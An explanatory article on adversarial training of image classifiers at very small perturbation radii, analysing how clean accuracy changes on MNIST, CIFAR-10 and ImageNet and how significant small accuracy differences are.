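# Adversarial training at very small perturbation radii and its effect on clean accuracy

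## What adversarial training is and how small a small radius is

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to increase the model's error. The algorithm can move each input at most a fixed distance from the original, called the radius and written ε. The method grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are altered images that look unchanged to a person but that a classifier gets wrong, often with high confidence.

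A network trained in this way resists such alterations far better than one trained only on unaltered images (standard training), but it usually has lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a wide convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 percentage points. The same trade-off appears in *ExGrad* (2026), where increasing the weight on robustness in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised accuracy under attack from 50.23% to 53.12%.

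At much smaller radii, the loss of clean accuracy is hard to detect. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers at radii as low as a few hundredths of a unit on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their wide networks scored 76.97% after standard training and 77.26% after adversarial training at radius 0.03. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training with a well-chosen radius also improved results on unaltered recordings for two architectures.

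Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but when the radius is tiny it seems to leave accuracy unchanged or even raise it slightly. The loss may still be there but too small to measure, or training on the altered inputs may have some benefit of its own. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how much a given radius lets an image change and how large a difference in accuracy must be to stand out from noise.

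### The two objectives

Write x for an input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

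Here δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size. For each training image, the procedure looks for the change of size at most ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. At ε = 0 no change is allowed, so the adversarial objective becomes the standard one. Standard training is therefore adversarial training at radius 0, which gives a starting point for studying how accuracy changes as the radius grows.

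Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives a way to differentiate the nested maximum. If the functions are smooth enough, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the loss at the worst altered input. Training code can therefore find that input, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly and that the code finds only an approximate worst case, but in their experiments the procedure still lowered the adversarial loss steadily.

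### Finding the altered input

The cheapest method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by ε in that direction:

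x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This takes a single extra pass through the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can matter. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a coordinated change of half a grey level (0.5/255) in each shifts the output as much as moving about 295 values with average-sized weights across their full range. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions tend to cancel.

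The stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a step of size α along its sign. Where ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, step along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α.
3. If the step has gone outside the permitted region, return to the nearest point inside it.
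4. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. Salman and colleagues used three steps of 2ε/3 at every radius ε, enough to cross the full width of the permitted region.

The choice of attack matters less at small radii. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is often nearly linear close to the original image, so FGSM lands near the point that PGD finds. At large radii the two attacks find different points, and networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD. This failure is now known as catastrophic overfitting.

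Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its altered version. This is mixed training, because adversarial training in the strict sense uses only altered inputs.

### How large a radius is

A radius is meaningful only with a specified norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a grey level, which is one step on the usual 256-level scale, equals 1/255.

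For an image with n values the two norms are linked by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The perturbation reaches the upper limit on the right-hand side when every value changes by the same amount. FGSM does this, so the limit is realistic for L∞ attacks. √n is about 388 for a 224×224 colour image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32×32 pixels and 3,072 values. The table applies the formula to some very small radii and some common ones.

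| Image | Radius | Change per value, spread evenly (grey levels) | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224×224 | L2 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | L2 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | L∞ 0.5/255 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | L∞ 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | L2 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | L2 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | L∞ 0.5/255 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
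| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | L∞ 8/255 | 8 | 1.7 |

An L2 change of 0.05, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, shifts each value by about a thirtieth of a grey level. Saving the image in an ordinary file would erase the change, because values are rounded to whole levels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of the data, and this one is far smaller. But an attack could instead put the whole change into one colour value of one pixel, which would move that value by almost 13 levels.

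The same L2 radius also allows more change per value at lower resolution, if the change is spread evenly over the image. A radius of 0.05 allows seven times as much on a CIFAR-10 image as on an ImageNet image, because the ImageNet image is 224 pixels wide and the CIFAR-10 image is 32.

On ImageNet, an L∞ radius of half a grey level permits a change with an L2 length of 0.76, fifteen times the L2 radius of 0.05. Half a grey level was the smallest L∞ radius that Salman and colleagues tried, so their L∞ models start well above the bottom of their L2 range.

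Researchers usually compare defences at larger radii. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and L∞ 4/255 on ImageNet. They took these thresholds from the established literature, and each is small enough that an image's correct label should not change. The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at the stated radius. An L2 radius of 3 is also common in research on ImageNet, and Salman and colleagues call models trained at that radius highly robust. Newer work sometimes covers a range of radii. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), for example, tests CIFAR-10 models at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

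### Reading a difference of a few tenths of a point

The wide ImageNet network gained 0.29 points at radius 0.03, or about 145 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A gain this small may not be a real improvement.

Measured accuracy depends on which images are in the test set. For a model with accuracy p on n randomly drawn images, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 0.19 points on ImageNet at 76% accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports accuracies for standard networks of 92.20% on CIFAR-10 and 99.31% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the standard errors are about 0.27 and 0.08 points. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), the standard model scored 99.48% on MNIST and two adversarially trained models scored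 99.46% and 99.43%, which means they classified two and five fewer images correctly.

Both networks were tested on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison than separate test sets would. With separate test sets, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 0.27 points on ImageNet, and a gain of 0.29 points would be unremarkable. For the paired comparison, let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the total number of test images. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons wherever practicable, because models tend to agree on which test items are hard and the shared difficulty cancels.

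Whether the 0.29-point difference is statistically significant depends on how often the two networks disagree. If they disagree on 5,000 images, the standard error is 0.14 points and the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.57, which barely excludes zero. If they disagree on 7,500, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.63, which includes zero. Salman and colleagues report only the accuracies, but they released the networks, so anyone with the validation set can count the disagreements.

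Even a clear paired result only shows that one network beats another. A second training run at the same radius would produce a different network, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) reports that the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with 500 random seeds ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. The standard deviation for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 0.10 points over 50 seeds, which is probably too low because all 50 runs started from the same pretrained weights. Even taken at face value, it means that two runs with identical settings will differ by more than 0.28 points about one time in twenty.

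Very little of this spread reflects real differences in quality, according to Jordan (2023) in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks 60,000 times with the same settings. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Most of the spread therefore came from the limited size of the test set. This gives some support to comparisons of single runs. However, the finding concerns standard training, and it did not hold when training and test data came from different distributions. Training on altered images and testing on clean ones is arguably such a case, though a very mild one at a tiny radius.

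Repeating a run only a few times still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two variants of a system, each trained with three seeds, differed by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. Most papers report only one run. Picard suspects that many published gains are overstated because researchers adjust and retrain until they get a lucky seed. A study that trains at nine small radii and highlights the best one has nine chances to get a good result by luck.

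On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a drop of one percentage point in clean accuracy is larger than sampling error would usually produce, even in an unpaired comparison. It can therefore serve as the threshold for the onset radius, defined here as the smallest tested radius at which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by at least one point. This threshold is coarse on MNIST, where a network that misclassifies 0.7% of digits would have to more than double its errors to reach it.

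## MNIST and CIFAR-10 at increasing radii

### An early gain on handwritten digits

An early sign that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy came from MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, on both clean and FGSM examples at an L∞ radius of 0.25. The networks took each digit as a list of 784 pixel values, without the information about neighbouring pixels that a convolutional network uses. In a network with 240 units per layer, test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits.

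They then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. Standard training overfitted slightly at this size and gave an error of 1.14%. Mixed training gave 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in a fifth, an average of 0.782%.

The smaller network's gain is within sampling error, but the larger network's is about 2.6 standard errors even in an unpaired comparison, so the choice of test digits probably does not explain it. The larger network was a poor baseline, though, because the smaller one had already reached 0.94% with standard training. The best mixed-training network made about 16 fewer errors than that, a difference that would be significant only if the two networks' predictions differed on fewer than about 65 digits. The stopping rule also changed. The original maxout recipe stopped training when the error on clean validation digits stopped falling, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that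 this error had gone flat under mixed training, so they used the error on altered validation digits instead.

They also asked whether ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, could do the same job. Logistic regression shows how the two methods differ. With weights w, offset b and labels y of −1 or +1, the standard loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The worst change within L∞ radius ε lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

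log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

L1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, and this penalty remains however large the margin becomes. In the adversarial loss, the same quantity is inside the exponential, so it stops mattering once the margin is much larger than ε‖w‖₁. In the maxout networks, even a first-layer weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the adversarial radius, left more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but did not improve test error. When a model is too simple to reach large margins, the adversarial penalty does not fade, and adversarial training makes the model's underfitting worse.

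A radius of 0.25 is almost 64 grey levels. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so a change of this size leaves most pixels on the same side of the midpoint, and people can still read the digits. Applied to all 784 values, the change has an L2 length of 7, while a typical digit image has a length of about 9.2 according to *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. In a photograph, shading carries much of the information, and 64 grey levels is eight times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. A radius that does no harm on MNIST may therefore be unsafe for photographs.

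### Clean accuracy at each radius

Tsipras and colleagues tested several radii on both datasets, which makes it easier to see the radius at which clean accuracy begins to fall. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10. At each radius, they trained one network only on images altered by PGD and another on batches that were half clean and half altered.

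The standard networks scored 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies as percentages. A negative cost is a gain, and robust accuracy is measured against attacks at the radius in that row.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, mixed | Clean, adversarial | Cost of adversarial training (points) | Robust, standard | Robust, mixed | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
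| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 99.43 | 99.36 | −0.05 | 29.45 | 95.29 | 95.05 |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.2 | 99.22 | 98.99 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 90.79 | 92.86 |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 99.17 | 97.37 | 1.94 | 0.00 | 89.51 | 89.92 |
| MNIST, L2 0.5 | 99.35 | 99.41 | −0.10 | 94.67 | 97.60 | 97.70 |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 99.29 | 99.24 | 0.07 | 56.42 | 87.71 | 88.59 |
| MNIST, L2 2.5 | 99.12 | 97.79 | 1.52 | 46.36 | 60.27 | 63.73 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 90.13 | 89.64 | 2.56 | 0.99 | 69.10 | 69.92 |
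| CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 88.27 | 86.54 | 5.66 | 0.08 | 55.60 | 57.79 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 84.72 | 79.57 | 12.63 | 0.00 | 37.56 | 41.93 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 20/255 | 92.04 | 91.77 | 0.43 | 45.60 | 83.94 | 84.70 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 80/255 | 88.95 | 88.38 | 3.82 | 8.80 | 67.29 | 68.69 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 320/255 | 81.74 | 75.75 | 16.45 | 3.30 | 34.45 | 39.76 |

On MNIST, adversarial training produced ten more correct answers than standard training at L2 0.5 and five more at L∞ 0.1. Both gains could be due to chance. In an unpaired comparison, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12 percentage points, which is larger than the ten-digit gain of 0.10 points. In a paired comparison, that gain would be significant only if there were at most 26 digits that just one of the two networks classified correctly. The networks would then have to share at least 51 of the better network's 59 errors. The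 loss of seven digits at L2 1.5 is just as uncertain.

The 0.32-point loss at L∞ 0.2 is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. It is well below the one-point threshold, but it raises the number of errors from 69 to 101, an increase of almost half. The onset radius on MNIST by the one-point threshold is L∞ 0.3 or L2 2.5.

On CIFAR-10, only the smallest loss in clean accuracy is in doubt, 0.43 percentage points at an L2 radius of 20/255 (about 0.08). It is 1.1 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. Random seeds alone could also produce it. With the standard deviation of 0.20 points that Picard found for CIFAR-10, two runs at identical settings would differ by at least 0.43 points about one time in eight. Adversarial training at this radius also raised accuracy under attack at the same radius from 45.60% to 84.70%.

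All the other CIFAR-10 losses in clean accuracy are at least six standard errors. The onset radius is 80/255 (about 0.31) in L2 and 2/255 in L∞. Since 2/255 was the smallest L∞ radius compared, and clean accuracy had already fallen by 2.56 points there, the onset would probably be lower with a finer set of radii.

The mixed networks lost less clean accuracy but were usually less robust. On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, mixing in clean images recovered 5.15 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.37 points. On MNIST at L∞ 0.3, it recovered 1.80 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.41. Mixed training did not reproduce the gain in clean accuracy that Goodfellow and colleagues found at L∞ 0.25. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.09 points at L∞ 0.2 and by 0.14 points at 0.3. The convolutional network started from an error of 0.69%, so it had less room to improve than their maxout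 network at 0.94%, and the attack was also stronger.

### Whether the cost starts at zero

One way to check for a hidden loss of clean accuracy at small radii is to assume that the loss is proportional to the radius and see whether the measurements fit.

On MNIST, the drop in clean accuracy stays near zero over a range of radii and then rises steeply, rather than growing in proportion to the radius. The drop was 1.52 points at an L2 radius of 2.5, so a proportional drop at 1.5 would be 0.91 points, but the measured drop was 0.07. At an L∞ radius of 0.3 the drop was 1.94 points, which would imply 0.65 points at 0.1, but the network trained at 0.1 was slightly more accurate than the standard one. These gaps are several times the sampling error.

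On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the drop in clean accuracy at L∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 is 1.28, 1.42 and 1.58 points per grey level, so it grows only slightly faster than the radius. For L2, if the drop were proportional to the radius, the 3.82 points at 80/255 would imply 0.96 points at 20/255. The measured drop is 0.43 points, which is lower by only about 1.4 standard errors. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could still reduce clean accuracy at every radius, with a drop at L2 0.08 that is too small to detect with 10,000 test images.

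The loss in clean accuracy depends on more than the length of the permitted change. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ radius of 2/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.43, but the loss was 1.26 points smaller than with an L2 radius of 0.31. This is likely because an L2 attack can concentrate its change in the few input values that affect the network most, whereas an L∞ attack can change each value only slightly.

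The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the model. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s at an L∞ radius of 0.2. Its accuracy on the training digits was 94.05%, compared with 98.38% for standard training. The convolutional network lost only 0.32 points on the test set at the same radius, even though its ten-class task is harder. The linear classifier's published test accuracies show a much larger drop, from 92.10% to 70.05%, but they must contain an error. Its reported accuracy under attack was 74.65%, and no classifier can do better under a worst-case attack than on clean images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The training figures alone fit the logistic-regression argument that a simple model cannot produce margins large enough to avoid the penalty.

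### Training on fewer images

Adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy depending on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues compared the clean accuracy of standard and adversarially trained networks on training sets of increasing size. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet that groups some of the original classes into broad categories such as dogs, birds and insects. The paper uses the following radii unless an experiment specifies others.

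| Dataset | L2 radius | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 0.005 |

With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST and more weakly on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than standard ones. Tsipras and colleagues see the altered images as a kind of data augmentation, which is most useful when a network has too few real examples.

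This is a reason to doubt that a gain on a small dataset will carry over to a larger one. It also suggests looking for gains on datasets with few images and with perturbations that a good classifier should ignore anyway. MNIST meets the second condition unusually well, which may be why the effect was strongest there. Tsipras and colleagues do not think a shortage of data explains the losses at larger radii. In their simple theoretical model, the trade-off persists even with unlimited data.

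### Extra images on CIFAR-10

More data can still raise both the clean and robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a wide ResNet at L∞ 8/255 with and without 500,000 extra unlabeled photographs from a large collection of tiny images, which they labeled with a standard classifier. The extra data raised clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93% and robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. When they used TRADES instead, clean accuracy rose from 82.74% to 88.36%.

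This is consistent with the training-set-size experiment, because Tsipras and colleagues compared two training methods on the same images, while Gowal and colleagues compared one method on different amounts of data. Measuring how much the extra images narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training would require training a standard network on them too. If that network also improved, the gap narrowed by less than the six points the adversarial network gained.

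Generated images could supply far more training data than a fixed collection of photographs. At the milder radius of L2 0.5, they might nearly eliminate the loss of clean accuracy, but the results of Gowal and colleagues cannot confirm this because their extra images were real and the six-point gain was at L∞ 8/255. At L2 128/255 (almost exactly 0.5), their best robust accuracy was 74.50% without extra photographs and 80.53% with them. Extra data therefore helped at this radius, but these figures don't measure the loss of clean accuracy. The RobustBench leaderboard is a good place to find candidate models because it lists both clean and robust accuracy and marks models that used extra data. But a model with high clean accuracy there may still be less accurate than a standard model of the same architecture trained on the same real and generated images, which is the right comparison.

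Without extra data, clean accuracy at L2 0.5 still looks well below what standard training achieves. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of 18-layer network at this radius, using a one-step attack that adjusts its own step size, and got clean accuracies of 81.94%, 81.50% and 82.53%. The standard network of Tsipras and colleagues scored 92.20%, about ten points higher, though the comparison is rough because the architectures and training schedules differ. The attack may account for part of the gap. It starts from random noise of length 0.5 and adds a step without bringing the result back within that radius, so some training images change by more than 0.5.

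Teymourian and colleagues also trained at four L∞ radii. Clean accuracy was 87.85% at 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255, 72.18% at 12/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. The drop from 4/255 to 8/255 was 7.95 points, close to the 6.97 points that Tsipras and colleagues had found with PGD eight years earlier. Newer one-step training has not reduced this drop. Because the smallest radius tested was 4/255, where a loss of several points is normal, the results cannot show the radius at which clean accuracy starts to fall.

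In another experiment, they kept the radius at 8/255 and varied the largest step that the attack could take. Clean accuracy was 83.97% when the maximum step was 1.5 times the radius, 79.84% at 2 times and 75.87% at 2.5 times. This eight-point spread is as large as the effect of doubling the radius from 4/255 to 8/255. Two papers that report the same small radius may therefore have trained on quite different perturbations, and comparing their clean accuracies could be misleading.

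### MNIST again in 2026

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports the most recent MNIST results, using a training radius of 7.5% of each digit's L2 length, or about 0.69 for a typical digit. Its differences of only two and five digits from the standard network are consistent with the results of Tsipras and colleagues, who saw no clear change in clean accuracy at L2 radii of 0.5 and 1.5.

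The paper calls the ordering of the networks inconclusive and suggests that a loss of clean accuracy may be invisible because MNIST accuracy is saturated, meaning that the networks already classify almost every digit correctly. Saturation would make a gain hard to see, since even a perfect network would improve on this one by only 0.52 points. It explains the missing loss less well, because clean accuracy has plenty of room to fall. At L2 2.5, the network of Tsipras and colleagues made 221 errors instead of 69. In the 2026 comparison, sampling error could hide a loss of up to about a quarter of a point, but a larger loss would probably have shown.

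Tuning can also hide a loss of accuracy. The paper's main proposal is a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation and penalises a network's sensitivity without searching for altered inputs. With fixed settings, this method lowered test accuracy by 1–2%. After further tuning, and selecting the network with the best validation accuracy from 25 random initialisations, it reached 99.53%, classifying five more digits correctly than standard training did.

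## ImageNet classifiers trained at fourteen radii

The CIFAR-10 results left open whether clean accuracy falls at very small radii. ImageNet is better suited to the question because its validation set is five times as large as the CIFAR-10 test set, and because Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5, four of them 0.1 or less. They also trained at five L∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They trained the networks to study their reuse on other tasks, and report the ImageNet accuracies in the paper's supplement.

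The sweep covers four architectures. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have 18 and 50 layers. WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 whose layers are two and four times as wide, so they compute more features. Salman and colleagues trained every network from scratch for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), using batches of 512 images and cutting the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. They kept these settings at every radius, including 0, so a difference between two networks of the same architecture comes from the radius or from chance. Because their computing resources were limited, they trained WRN-50-4 at fewer radii, and it has no L∞ results.

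### Accuracy at each radius

The table gives clean accuracy as a percentage, with the clean-accuracy cost in percentage points in brackets.

| Training radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| L2 0.01 | 69.90 (−0.11) | 75.68 (0.12) | 77.25 (−0.28) | 78.02 (−0.11) |
| L2 0.03 | 69.24 (0.55) | 75.76 (0.04) | 77.26 (−0.29) | 77.87 (0.04) |
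| L2 0.05 | 69.15 (0.64) | 75.59 (0.21) | 77.17 (−0.20) | 77.77 (0.14) |
| L2 0.1 | 68.77 (1.02) | 74.78 (1.02) | 76.74 (0.23) | 77.64 (0.27) |
| L2 0.25 | 67.43 (2.36) | 74.14 (1.66) | 76.21 (0.76) | 77.10 (0.81) |
| L2 0.5 | 65.49 (4.30) | 73.16 (2.64) | 75.11 (1.86) | 76.52 (1.39) |
| L2 1 | 62.32 (7.47) | 70.43 (5.37) | 73.41 (3.56) | 75.51 (2.40) |
| L2 3 | 53.12 (16.67) | 62.83 (12.97) | 66.90 (10.07) | 69.67 (8.24) |
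| L2 5 | 45.59 (24.20) | 56.13 (19.67) | 60.94 (16.03) | 65.20 (12.71) |
| L∞ 0.5/255 | 66.13 (3.66) | 73.73 (2.07) | 75.82 (1.15) | – |
| L∞ 1/255 | 63.46 (6.33) | 72.05 (3.75) | 74.65 (2.32) | – |
| L∞ 2/255 | 59.63 (10.16) | 69.10 (6.70) | 72.35 (4.62) | – |
| L∞ 4/255 | 52.49 (17.30) | 63.86 (11.94) | 68.41 (8.56) | – |
| L∞ 8/255 | 42.11 (27.68) | 54.53 (21.27) | 60.82 (16.15) | – |

ResNet-50 scored 75.80% after standard training and 75.76% after adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.03, a difference of 20 images. Accuracy fell to 74.78% at a radius of 0.1 and 62.83% at 3. The drop at 0.1, about 510 images, is surprising because a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

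The onset radius is L2 0.1 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and L2 0.5 for the two wider networks. The one-point threshold excludes some smaller losses that are probably real. At L2 0.25, the wide networks lost about 0.8 points, roughly three standard errors in an unpaired comparison. ResNet-18 lost 0.55 points at L2 0.03 and 0.64 points at L2 0.05, each about two standard errors.

### Why every L∞ network lost more than a point

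Even at 0.5/255, the smallest L∞ radius, all three networks lost more than a percentage point of clean accuracy. This agrees with the L2 results, because changing every pixel value by half a grey level has an L2 length of 0.76, which is above the L2 onset radius of all four networks.

An L2 radius of 0.76 allows every change that an L∞ radius of 0.5/255 allows, and many others, so L∞ training at 0.5/255 should reduce clean accuracy no more than L2 training at 0.76. Interpolating between the results for L2 radii of 0.5 and 1 gives estimated drops at 0.76 of 5.9 points for ResNet-18, 4.1 for ResNet-50 and 2.7 for WRN-50-2. The measured drops for L∞ training are smaller, at 3.7, 2.1 and 1.2 points.

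In all three networks, the drop in clean accuracy at L∞ 0.5/255 falls between the drops at L2 0.25 and L2 0.5. The drops at L∞ 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 also fall between those at two L2 radii. Interpolating between the L2 results shows that, at each of these L∞ radii, L∞ training lowers clean accuracy as much as L2 training at about half the L2 norm of the largest perturbation the L∞ radius allows (42% to 55%, depending on the network and radius).

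This gives a rough estimate of the L∞ radius at which any loss of clean accuracy would become undetectable. For ResNet-50, an L2 radius of 0.05 corresponds to an L∞ radius of about 0.07 grey levels, a seventh of the smallest L∞ radius in the sweep. The L∞ half of the table therefore cannot show whether a harmless L∞ radius exists.

### Whether the gains are real

WRN-50-2 gained 0.28, 0.29 and 0.20 points at the three smallest L2 radii. Each gain is about one standard error or less in an unpaired comparison. The three gains aren't independent, because they all use the same standard network as the baseline. If that network scored a quarter of a point low by chance, adversarial training would appear to help at every small radius.

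Salman and colleagues give a single accuracy for each setting and no error bars. They repeated some experiments ten times, but those repeats refitted finished networks to new datasets and did not retrain them on ImageNet. The file names in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), the public collection of the trained networks, give the architecture, norm and radius but no random seed, which also suggests one training run per setting.

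*ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 over 100 seeds, with the initial weights also varying. This matches Picard's figure for runs from pretrained weights and makes it easier to trust.

If WRN-50-2 varies by the same 0.1 points and radii of 0.05 or less make no difference, the three adversarially trained networks count as three repeats of standard training. Their average lead of 0.26 points over the one standard network would then be about 2.2 standard errors. With four architectures, at least one would show a lead this large by chance about one time in twenty. This result is suggestive, but it depends on a variability estimate from a different network and training procedure. Five runs at radius 0 and five at radius 0.03 would probably be enough to show whether the lead is real.

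The other architectures do not strengthen the case. Across all four networks and the three smallest radii, adversarial training raised clean accuracy in five comparisons and lowered it in seven, with an average decrease of 0.06 points.

For ResNet-50 and the wider networks, the table shows no detectable loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training at L2 0.05 or below. It does not establish an improvement, and in an unpaired comparison the data are still compatible with a loss of about half a point in ResNet-50 at L2 0.03.

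### A cost too small to see

ImageNet shows no clear sign of the pattern seen on MNIST, where clean accuracy stayed level over a range of radii and then fell steeply. From L2 0.1 to L2 5, WRN-50-4 lost between 2.4 and 3.2 points of clean accuracy per unit of radius. A straight line through zero with a slope of 2.7 fits these losses well and predicts losses of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.14 points at the three smallest radii. The measured losses were −0.11 (a gain), 0.04 and 0.14.

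ResNet-18 lost accuracy fastest at small radii: 10.2 points per unit of radius at L2 0.1, 7.5 at L2 1 and 4.8 at L2 5. If the smallest radii were harmless to this network, the loss per unit would start near zero and rise. Only WRN-50-2's accuracy looks level at the smallest radii, and that depends on the same doubtful baseline.

The accuracies are therefore consistent with a loss of clean accuracy that grows from zero as the radius increases, and also with one that appears only beyond some threshold. The two are hard to distinguish using accuracy measurements alone. If two networks disagree on a tenth of the images, detecting a loss of 0.03 percentage points at two standard errors would require more than four million test images, and repeated training runs to average out the effect of the seed.

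### Does a wider network tolerate a larger radius?

Among the three versions of ResNet-50, the wider ones lost less accuracy at every radius from L2 0.1 upwards. At L2 1, the ordinary network lost 5.37 points, the double-width network 3.56 and the quadruple-width network 2.40. The two wide networks lost almost the same amount at radii below L2 0.5, so quadrupling the width was better than doubling it only at larger radii.

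The apparent jump in onset radius from 0.1 to 0.5 exaggerates the effect because the sweep skips many radii. Interpolation puts the one-point loss at about L2 0.10 for ResNet-50, 0.30 for WRN-50-2 and 0.33 for WRN-50-4. At 0.1, ResNet-50 exceeded a one-point loss by only ten images, and its loss was 0.45 points above a straight line between its results at 0.05 and 0.25. That line reaches a one-point loss at 0.16.

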